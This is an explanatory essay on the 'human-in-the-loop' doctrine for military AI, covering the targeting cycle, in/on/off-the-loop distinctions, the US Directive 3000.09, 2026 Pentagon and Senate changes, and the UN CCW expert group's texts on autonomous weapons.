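# The "human-in-the-loop" doctrine for military AI and the philosophical roots of its emphasis on human judgement

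## The decision loop in a weapon, and where a person can stand in it

"Human in the loop" means that a machine cannot complete an action, in military use an attack, until a person has approved it. Governments and armed forces have built a doctrine around this phrase and several rival phrases, which requires people to keep judgement or control over the use of force. No single document contains the doctrine. Part of it is law, much of it is departmental policy, and a good deal consists of statements to the press. It also covers nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a White House rule that forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear use.

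The human-in-the-loop doctrine is a response to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and engage them (apply force to them) without further human action. Simple versions have existed for decades, and armed forces are now considering using them much more widely. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It did not publish the new text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the report. The revision says that in current practice "a human initiates actions", and it looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The phrase "in the loop" is loose enough that both statements can be true. The term "autonomous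 weapons" is just as loose, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what it means.

People defend the doctrine on four main grounds. A person may catch the machine's errors. The law of war may require human judgement. Somebody must be answerable for each death. And a machine that kills a person may wrong that person in a way a human killer would not. The first ground concerns people's abilities, while the last two depend more on what kind of beings people are, and so bring in two terms from philosophy. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be blamed for what it does, as a sane adult can and a landmine can't. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. A being can be conscious without being a moral agent, since a newborn baby feels pain and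 nobody blames it for anything. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing that felt nothing could still be a moral agent. How much the doctrine needs either notion depends on what the person in the loop is there to do, which depends on how an attack runs.

### One strike, step by step

Armed forces organise attacks in a targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. A course guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, divides the cycle into six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, planning and executing the mission, and assessment. Staff officers have time to work through all six for a target such as a bridge, but a target that turns up unexpectedly requires a faster procedure, called dynamic targeting. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine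 (2018) and the U.S. Army's targeting manual both divide this procedure into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is colloquially called the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*.

Suppose a brigade is taking rocket fire from somewhere in a valley. Its commander has already established that rocket launchers are worth hitting, the hospital is off limits, and one armed drone is available. The strike then goes as follows, in plainer words than the manuals use.

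1. *Find.* A surveillance drone films the valley, and software marks a warm, truck-sized object under some trees. People chose where the drone would look. Somebody now decides whether the mark deserves a closer look.
2. *Identify.* An analyst works out what the object is and whose it is. Soldiers call the result positive identification. Italy, in a note to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), places it in the "fix" step of dynamic targeting. Somebody has to decide that this is a launcher and that it belongs to the enemy.
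3. *Select.* There may be three launchers and only one missile. Somebody ranks the launchers and matches the weapon to the target.
4. *Approve.* A person with the authority to order the attack says yes or no, or says "wait".
5. *Engage.* The crew fires. If the missile takes thirty seconds to arrive and the crew can still steer it, they have most of those thirty seconds in which to send it into an empty field. If they can't steer it, nobody has anything left to decide.
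6. *Assess.* Somebody studies the pictures and decides whether the launcher is out of action, whether to strike again, and whether the strike hurt anyone it should not have. The answer feeds the next search.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, gives the people in this sequence three duties. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, and it matters most at the identification step. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so it falls mainly to whoever approves the attack. Precautions are the duty to take feasible care throughout, such as by checking again, choosing a smaller warhead, waiting for a bus to pass, or calling off the attack when the facts change.

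Counting the commander's advance instructions, there are at least seven points at which a person may decide something, and usually several people are involved. Political statements about the loop tend to concern only one of these points, the approval. Software can take over a great deal before then without anyone breaking a rule that requires human approval. A decision-support system, for example, is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve but does not fire anything. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the most basic military AI systems as analytic tools that aggregate data and detect patterns. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a more ambitious tool, built to generate the target options.

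When software helps select targets but does not fire, the person who uses it counts as in the loop. Yet that person may be approving a target that the software found, identified and ranked, based on a picture of the situation that it also assembled. If that picture leaves out a bus, the person will decide without taking it into account.

### Where the image of a loop comes from

In control engineering, a loop is a chain of cause and effect that closes on itself. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on or off, and then measures the temperature that the boiler has changed. If a man watches a thermometer and turns a valve instead, he is literally in the loop, and without him nothing regulates the room. Engineers who design aircraft controls similarly analyse the pilot as a component of the system that responds with a certain delay.

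The military meaning of "loop" also comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, who described air combat as a repeated cycle of four stages, now known as the OODA loop. Eddins's *Optimizing the Data Loop* defines the stages as observation (collecting data on the situation), orientation (forming an accurate picture from the data), decision (choosing a course of action) and action (carrying it out). The pilot who completes the cycle faster than his opponent gains the advantage.

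Boyd's favourite evidence for the loop came from the Korean War, and it was weaker than he thought. He held that American F-86 fighters had shot down Soviet-built MiG-15s at a rate of about eleven to one. In a 1978 briefing he attributed this to the F-86's bubble canopy, which helped the pilot observe, and its hydraulic controls, which helped him act. Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* argues that the ratio was inflated, and that a lower one leaves little for the loop to explain. The idea remained in use even after the ratio was disputed.

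The doctrine has inherited two different views of the person's role in the loop. In control engineering, the person completes the loop. Boyd's followers treat the loop as a race, in which the person becomes the slowest part once computers can run the other stages.

The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan*, issued in May 2009, is a clear example of the second way of thinking. It projected that by 2047 technology would cut a full OODA cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds, turning the loop into a "perceive and act" vector. To gain speed, people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. The plan made lethal decisions by machines conditional on political and military leaders first resolving the legal and ethical questions. It also called for people to be able to override an aircraft or change its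 level of autonomy at any point in a mission.

Three years later, opponents of autonomous weapons were using the same vocabulary. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a treaty banning weapons that could select and engage targets without human intervention. It sorted robotic weapons into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop, a division it presented as already in common use. The campaigners brought these terms into the debate over a ban, where they remained in use. DiNapoli, writing fourteen years later, still cites *Losing Humanity* for the definition of a weapon with a human in the loop.

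### In, on and off the loop

Stated exactly, the three positions are these:

- *In the loop:* the weapon engages only after a person has approved that engagement.
- *On the loop:* the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- *Off the loop* (or "out of the loop"): the weapon engages with no person approving or supervising at the time.

The word "that" makes the first definition stricter than Human Rights Watch's own wording, which requires only that the robot deliver force "with a human command". An order to hunt for radars is such a command.

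The first two positions differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether because he is distracted or dead or because the enemy has jammed his radio. A weapon with a person in the loop doesn't fire, and so may let a missile through, while a weapon with a person on the loop fires anyway and may kill the wrong people.

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, uses "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and also for weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a difference. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, includes every weapon with a human on the loop, however good the supervision. Two people arguing about autonomous weapons may well have different sets of weapons in mind.

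Here is how some real systems come out.

| System | How it attacks | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper, a remotely piloted drone | Crew in a ground station picks the target and fires | In |
| Patriot air-defence missile, semi-automatic mode | Computer tracks and classifies; operator orders the launch | In |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Computer launches unless the operator stops it | On |
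| Phalanx ship's gun, automatic mode, crew watching | Radar and computer find, track and fire at incoming missiles | On |
| Phalanx, automatic mode, nobody watching | The same | Off |
| Harpy loitering munition | Circles over an area and dives on radars that it detects | Off |
| Landmine | Explodes under whoever steps on it | Off, if it "selects" at all |
| Drone that loses its link after the operator has picked a target | Homes in by itself | In at approval, off afterwards |

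The Reaper clearly has a human in the loop for firing, but it may not always have one for flying. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, said that having people physically fly each Predator and Reaper "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot to supervise a fleet of small aircraft that largely operated themselves, with a human still deciding on airstrikes. That pilot would be on the loop for flying and in the loop for airstrikes. A claim that a weapon has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the function.

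Patriot and Phalanx show that the hardware doesn't determine a person's position in the decision loop either. An operator can change that position by flipping a switch or leaving the room. Whether Phalanx is an autonomous weapon therefore depends on its mode and who is at the console. Having a person there doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 with crews on duty.

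The Harpy is an Israeli munition launched towards an area where its users expect enemy radars. A newer version can stay in the air for up to nine hours. When a Harpy detects the right kind of radar signal, it dives on the source, and no one has to approve the dive. It is about as clear a case of an "off the loop" weapon as any in service, although people choose the area, the hours and the type of target.

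Landmines are hard for everybody to classify. A mine does, in a sense, select its victim with no person involved, possibly decades after the person who laid it has died. If "selecting" a target only means responding to a signal that meets a preset condition, then a mine selects by weight as a Harpy selects by radar emission, and armies have used autonomous weapons for a very long time. If selecting means telling targets from non-targets, an ordinary pressure mine doesn't do it, and the Harpy does it only to the extent that radar signals alone distinguish military objects. Officials can avoid the question by excluding mines from their rules, as the U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does.

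The drone that loses its link is the most topical case on the list, because jamming the radio link is the obvious defence against a small remotely piloted drone, and guidance that works without the link is the obvious response. An operator marks a vehicle on the screen, the link drops a few seconds before impact, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Under the directive this counts as semi-autonomous, because the operator selected the target and the drone only guides itself to it. That seems right about the choice of target, but no one can call the drone off if a child walks up to the vehicle in those last seconds.

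If the jamming starts a little earlier, before the operator has marked anything, and the drone goes on to search for a vehicle by itself, it has become an autonomous weapon, even though the airframe, the software and the enemy jammer haven't changed.

### Which decision, and how long before

These cases are ambiguous in two ways. The first is what the person has approved. It could be a specific target (the launcher under the trees), a class of targets (any launcher of that model in the valley), or the whole attack (clearing the valley of launchers by nightfall). An official could describe each of these as a human decision to use force, and "human in the loop" fits all three unless someone asks for detail.

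Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank. An officer who picks out six tanks on a road and fires six missiles at them has therefore selected the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves and he doesn't know which missile will hit which tank. If he instead sends the six missiles to search for tanks of that model, the missiles select the targets.

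One reason to draw the line about there is that the first officer has seen his targets and can notice what is next to them, while the second has approved only a description. The weapon will hit whatever matches that description, including a tank whose crew is trying to surrender or a wreck with children playing on it. The line is less clear in practice, because a formation can scatter or other vehicles can join it after the officer has looked at it.

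The wording in the Pentagon's 2026 revision is much less demanding. If a system has a human in the loop whenever "a human initiates actions", a person who launches a Harpy seems to be in the loop.

The other ambiguity is about when a person must exercise control. Suppose a commander authorises a munition in the morning to attack only radars, within an area of ten kilometres by ten, until three in the afternoon. At one o'clock, it dives on a radar. It is unclear whether the commander was in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine asked in 2014 whether it would be enough for human commanders to set the mission parameters, or whether their input had to come within a specified period. The Dutch government has defended a version of the more permissive answer, called the "wider loop", in which people exercise control when they plan the attack.

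The generous answer has some merit. Every weapon leaves a gap between decision and effect. Artillery crews fire at places they can't see, and everyone still accepts that a person chose the target. A commander who has studied the area and limited the attack's duration and targets may well understand the attack better than a tired operator who has four seconds to look at a blurred image.

The argument against counting an early approval is that circumstances can change before the strike. A truck moving at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres during a missile's ten-second flight, and could cover 450 kilometres during a Harpy's nine hours. When the commander approved the attack in the morning, there was perhaps no radar beside the school; the enemy parked it there at noon. His rule was reasonable when he made it, but nobody ever considered a strike next to that school. There is no fixed number of minutes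 after which an approval is out of date. An hour over an empty stretch of sea may matter less than thirty seconds over a market street. On the strict definition above, the commander is out of the loop at one o'clock, since he neither approved that engagement nor was watching when it happened. Those who find this too harsh are proposing a different definition, in which the loop includes the whole attack.

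### How much time a person has

The case for moving people out of the loop is strongest in air defence, where there is little time to decide. A ship's radar first detects an incoming missile 25 km away. The missile arrives in about 83 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 25 seconds if it travels at 1,000 metres per second.

The operator doesn't get all of that time. Suppose the system needs ten seconds to form a steady track and classify it, the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, and the interceptor takes five seconds to fly that distance. The slower missile crosses the 5 km mark about 67 seconds after detection, so the interceptor has to launch by second 62, which leaves the operator about 52 seconds to think. The faster missile crosses the mark after 20 seconds, so the interceptor has to launch by second 15, and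 the operator has five seconds. If four fast missiles arrive together, he has little more than a second for each.

In fifty-two seconds an operator can look at the screen, check a flight schedule and try the radio, but in five he can do little more than press a button. Putting him on the loop gives him no more time; it only changes what happens if he doesn't act. The faster object is easier to judge, because no airliner flies at 1,000 metres per second, while many fly at around 250. The slower object might be carrying passengers, so the operator has more time for the harder judgement here, but that may not be true in other cases.

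Attackers are rarely so short of time, and the pressure on them comes instead from the number of decisions. Suppose one operator supervises forty armed drones, each of which finds a possible target every ten minutes and may strike only after he approves it. He receives 240 requests an hour, or one every fifteen seconds. If he needs a minute to check carefully whether a target is military, who is nearby and whether the strike can wait, he can handle 60 requests an hour. He could keep up with ten drones, but with forty he ends the first hour with 180 requests unanswered, and many of those targets will have moved.

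His superiors can add operators or ground some of the drones. They can also tell him to check faster or let him approve targets in batches, which requires no extra operators and keeps every drone flying. At fifteen seconds a request he would clear the queue, but each approval would get a quarter of the checking. He would still be in the loop by the strict definition, since no drone would fire without his consent. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 worried about roughly this. A tool that produces target options within seconds, like the one Tucker describes, would lengthen the queue unless it also shortened the time a person needs to check each one.

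## What armed forces and states now require

Directive 3000.09, the best known of the main official texts, doesn't require a person to check every target, and none of the texts specifies how long a person must spend checking one. The U.S. Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. As departmental policy, it binds only the American armed forces, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others, but no treaty deals specifically with them. States have discussed one at the United Nations for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

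### The American directive

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes. "The use of force" could mean one missile hitting one truck, or a whole afternoon's operation. A weapon designed to allow human judgement can still be used without anyone exercising it, although a separate rule requires users to act with "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war.

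The Pentagon's directive deliberately omits the phrase "in the loop" because requiring a human in the loop would rule out autonomous weapons, which by definition engage targets without waiting for anyone's consent. Much of the text sets out how officials may approve such weapons.

Officials often describe the directive differently. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is false on the strict definition. It is true if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop, but nearly every weapon ever made would meet that standard. In another statement that month, carried by NDTV, the Pentagon said more specifically that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That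 may well be an accurate account of how American forces were using AI at the time, but the directive does not require them to keep using it that way.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, or commanders want to use the weapon on different targets or in a different environment, it may have to go through both stages again.

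At the first stage, reviewers examine plans and designs. They must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, that it will otherwise stop or request input from an operator, and that its design takes account of risks to anything that isn't a target. By the second stage, they need test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to fool the weapon. The weapon must also have trained operators, understandable controls and a completed legal review.

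Reviewers assessing a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy would want evidence that it stays inside its assigned area, such as a ten-kilometre square, and stops at a set time, such as three in the afternoon. They ought to ask what it does about a radar next to a school. They would not have to establish that anyone will look at the radar before the munition dives on it.

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

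- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only equipment ("materiel");
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

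The second exemption covers air-defence systems such as Phalanx and Patriot, whose crews may have five seconds to decide. It is also looser than the word "supervised" suggests, because the directive's glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one *designed* to let an operator step in and end an engagement. Read literally, this includes a Phalanx running in automatic mode with nobody watching it, so the directive has no separate category for that case.

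The directive treats people as a special kind of target only by limiting the exemption to weapons that fire at equipment. An automatic gun that defends a base by shooting down rockets is exempt, while one that shoots at approaching soldiers needs both senior approvals, even with a crew at the console. But the directive doesn't forbid the second gun, and equipment can have people inside it, like the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

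The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review altogether in cases of "urgent military need", but not the general rule about human judgement. The review is therefore easiest to bypass in wartime, when such needs arise and the Pentagon is most likely to want new autonomous weapons quickly.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities as well as mines. It has several rules on testing AI inside weapons, so NOTUS overstates the gap in reporting that it doesn't cover the testing of AI. Separate software that compiles a list of targets for officers to approve seems to fall outside the directive, even though such software may affect who dies more than a missile's guidance does.

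### What Washington changed in 2026

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 goes well beyond the directive in what it anticipates. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting foresees AI-initiated actions and warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not itself authorise such systems, and any new weapon of that kind would still need its two approvals or a waiver.

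The same document warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automated targeting states that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for what their forces strike and when. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply any.

It also contains new material on reducing harm to civilians. Weeks before approving it, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base. NOTUS, writing about what appears to be the same strike, reports that American forces had listed the school as a military facility because their data was out of date. Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't help much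 if that person has the wrong information about the target.

Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that President Trump was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and a new directive may already have replaced the 2023 directive or may soon do so.

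Expectations for the revision varied. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Their views don't quite conflict, because reliability reduces the risk of hitting the wrong target, whereas Gallego fears that war will become too easy. A perfectly reliable weapon would presumably make that problem worse.

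Horowitz did want Congress to write the human role into law, and the Senate Armed Services Committee took a step in that direction on 10 June, when it finished its draft of the annual defence bill. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It repeats the vague phrase but adds some detail to it:

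- operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms must allow them to take manual control;
- the system must give them adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the department must maintain a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

If the final law contained the first item and the courts or the Pentagon read it strictly, the United States would have something close to a rule that a human must be on the loop. A munition that flies for hours out of radio contact can pass the directive's review if it stays within its time and area limits, but it is hard to see how anyone could supervise it. On a lenient reading, the system would only have to allow supervision, and a link that works until the enemy jams it would be enough.

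According to NOTUS, the draft also forbids the military to plan attacks with AI without the same "appropriate levels" of judgement. This would extend the standard to the target-listing software that the directive leaves out. Another clause would keep AI out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and it gave the job of checking them to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it, and it is uncertain which of these provisions, if any, have become law.

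### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While Congress was drafting, the Pentagon fell out with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over what the company's technology should be allowed to do. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, Anthropic insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. Bloomberg did not say in the report how the dispute ended, but still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks.

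Anthropic's two demands rest on different grounds. The first rests on the technology not yet being reliable enough, so a company that held only this view would be asking for a delay until the technology improved. The second, that people should make the final decision, could be a permanent principle. It is also stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, because it requires a human in the loop in the strict sense.

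Neither demand would have kept Claude out of targeting. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If a person approved each attack, the company's condition was met, at least formally. How carefully those people could check the attacks depends on how many of them there were and how long they had been preparing the list.

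### The text that the UN experts wrote

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a proposed new one would cover autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The member states left the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which could adopt a text only by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 the group met for a total of thirty days under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to write the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

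GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, gives the fullest picture of what the group was working on. It defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if it is told in advance what kind of target to look for. A commander who launches a Harpy is therefore using a LAWS, even though "a human initiates" the attack in the Pentagon's sense.

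The draft's standard for such weapons is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it treats as necessary for compliance with international law. Since nobody intervenes when the weapon chooses its target and attacks, people have to exercise that control at other times, by setting limits before the launch or by switching the weapon off. Requiring approval of each engagement would ban LAWS altogether, which the group wasn't proposing.

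The draft lists five measures by which states should ensure this control:

1. Forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
2. Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission.
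4. People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
5. It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

These measures are much more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second would let a lawyer ask how many times a particular drone may strike before it has to stop, a question that isn't explicit in the American directive. Other measures are weaker. The fourth, for example, allows forces to use a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it destroys itself at the end.

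The draft states that certain uses of LAWS are "prohibited", but only that states "should" take the five measures. The prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, attacks on civilians, and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Almost all of this is already law for every weapon, so most of what would be new is in the measures that states "should" take.

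Whether human control is a new legal requirement or part of existing law was disputed throughout. In the December draft, the chairman moved the phrase from the part that restates existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. There it looks more like an additional duty. If human control is merely what IHL already requires, a state that believes it complies with IHL has nothing further to do.

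### What the experts cut

By July 2026, when the chairman circulated a draft of the final report, the fifth measure had lost its second half. The human-control paragraph now had four measures and no longer included the limit to military targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, asked for the limit to be restored in a more precise form.

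The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives temporarily because of how they are used. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't change like this, so a weapon that recognises tanks is less likely to hit something the law protects. The weakness of the rule is that an enemy could protect soldiers from autonomous weapons, though not from other weapons, by putting them in buses.

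The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that react to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The July draft contained no such ban. The ICRC gave three reasons for it. First, it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. The first reason may weaken if someone one day builds a machine that can recognise surrender, but the other two don't depend on how well the weapon works.

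Even without these additions, the ICRC thought the July draft good enough to start negotiations and urged states to keep it intact, but they changed it. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, Austria complained that the outcome had fallen well below its expectations. In the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate speaks of "important paragraphs deleted" and of partly fundamental changes that a few delegations proposed at the last minute. He didn't name the paragraphs or the delegations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged that the final report didn't reflect all the group's progress, but called it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

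One late change seems to have been to the central phrase. On 1 September Human Rights Watch was already asking the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", in a statement published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Three days later Türkiye's delegate referred to the text's mentions of "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript of the last day, and the chairman used the same word order when he presented the adopted report. Software produced both transcripts, so they are weak evidence for exact wording. But if the report does say "control and human judgement", it no longer explicitly states that the control has to be human, and a machine such as an aircraft's autopilot can also exercise control.

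On the last day, before the group adopted the definition, the chairman read out how its members understood it. The definition depends on what a weapon is capable of; the group had considered and rejected proposals to base it on the weapon's purpose or primary function. It covers a weapon that selects its own targets within a class, but not one that attacks a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attackers have themselves picked out.

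The American directive draws its line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in almost exactly the same place, and even uses the same example of the formation. But it classifies a weapon by how the Pentagon intends to use it. A drone whose software can hunt for tanks by itself is semi-autonomous under the directive if the army intends to use it only against tanks that an operator has marked. The chairman's reading would make it a LAWS because it can hunt by itself.

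### Agreement with reservations

Türkiye joined the consensus, but its statement shows how narrowly a state could read the text. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It reads "must" as reflecting only obligations that a given state already has. Türkiye added that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the modern law on attacks, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

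Russia reached a similar position with different arguments. At the September meeting, its delegate said that human control was important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that LAWS could reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. A state that holds all these views can endorse human control without changing any of its weapons.

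Britain warmly welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that would "command broad support", but didn't call for a binding treaty. Since 2022 British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase is close to the one in the UN draft, but Britain interprets it permissively, so people can meet the requirement by setting a weapon's limits in advance, without watching it in real time.

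States that speak of prohibiting autonomous weapons don't all want to prohibit the same ones. China said that it supported the development of rules within the CCW and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate, which is compatible with almost any outcome. It had been more specific in a 2022 paper for the expert group, which described unacceptable autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to evolve by learning. A ban drafted on those lines would seem not to cover a weapon with an off switch.

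Most states wanted to go further. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, a figure the ICRC cites in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The General Assembly votes by majority, so it can pass a resolution over the objections of a few military powers, but it can't make them sign a treaty.

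CCW members held their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The members instead agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, during which the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

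Some delegations had rejected the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority favoured a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem fair, because the group now has to produce an instrument, which was never its job before, but the states that objected to binding rules in 2026 will still be able to object in 2028.

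### One drone under three standards

The American directive, the UN draft and the campaigners' proposals all require a human role, but their differences become clear when they are applied to a single weapon. Suppose a brigade has a small armed drone that can fly for two hours. Its software recognises a model of six-wheeled truck that the enemy army uses. A few local farmers have bought the same model second-hand. The enemy jams the radio link, so nobody can call the drone back, but it will destroy itself after two hours.

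The table's UN entries come from the December 2025 draft, in which the fifth measure was still complete. The last column combines the ICRC's two proposals with the position of Stop Killer Robots, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

| Use of the drone | US directive | UN draft | Campaigners and ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
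| An operator marks one truck, the link drops, and the drone homes in | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Not a LAWS | Outside the proposed bans |
| The drone searches a set area for any truck of that model | Autonomous, allowed after two senior approvals | LAWS, allowed if its effects can be anticipated and limited | Allowed with restrictions, but only if people can meaningfully control it |
| The drone searches the same area for men carrying rifles | Autonomous, allowed after two senior approvals | LAWS, contrary to the fifth measure | Banned |

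All three standards allow the first use, although nobody can call the drone off in its last seconds. They emphasise the choice of target much more than what happens afterwards.

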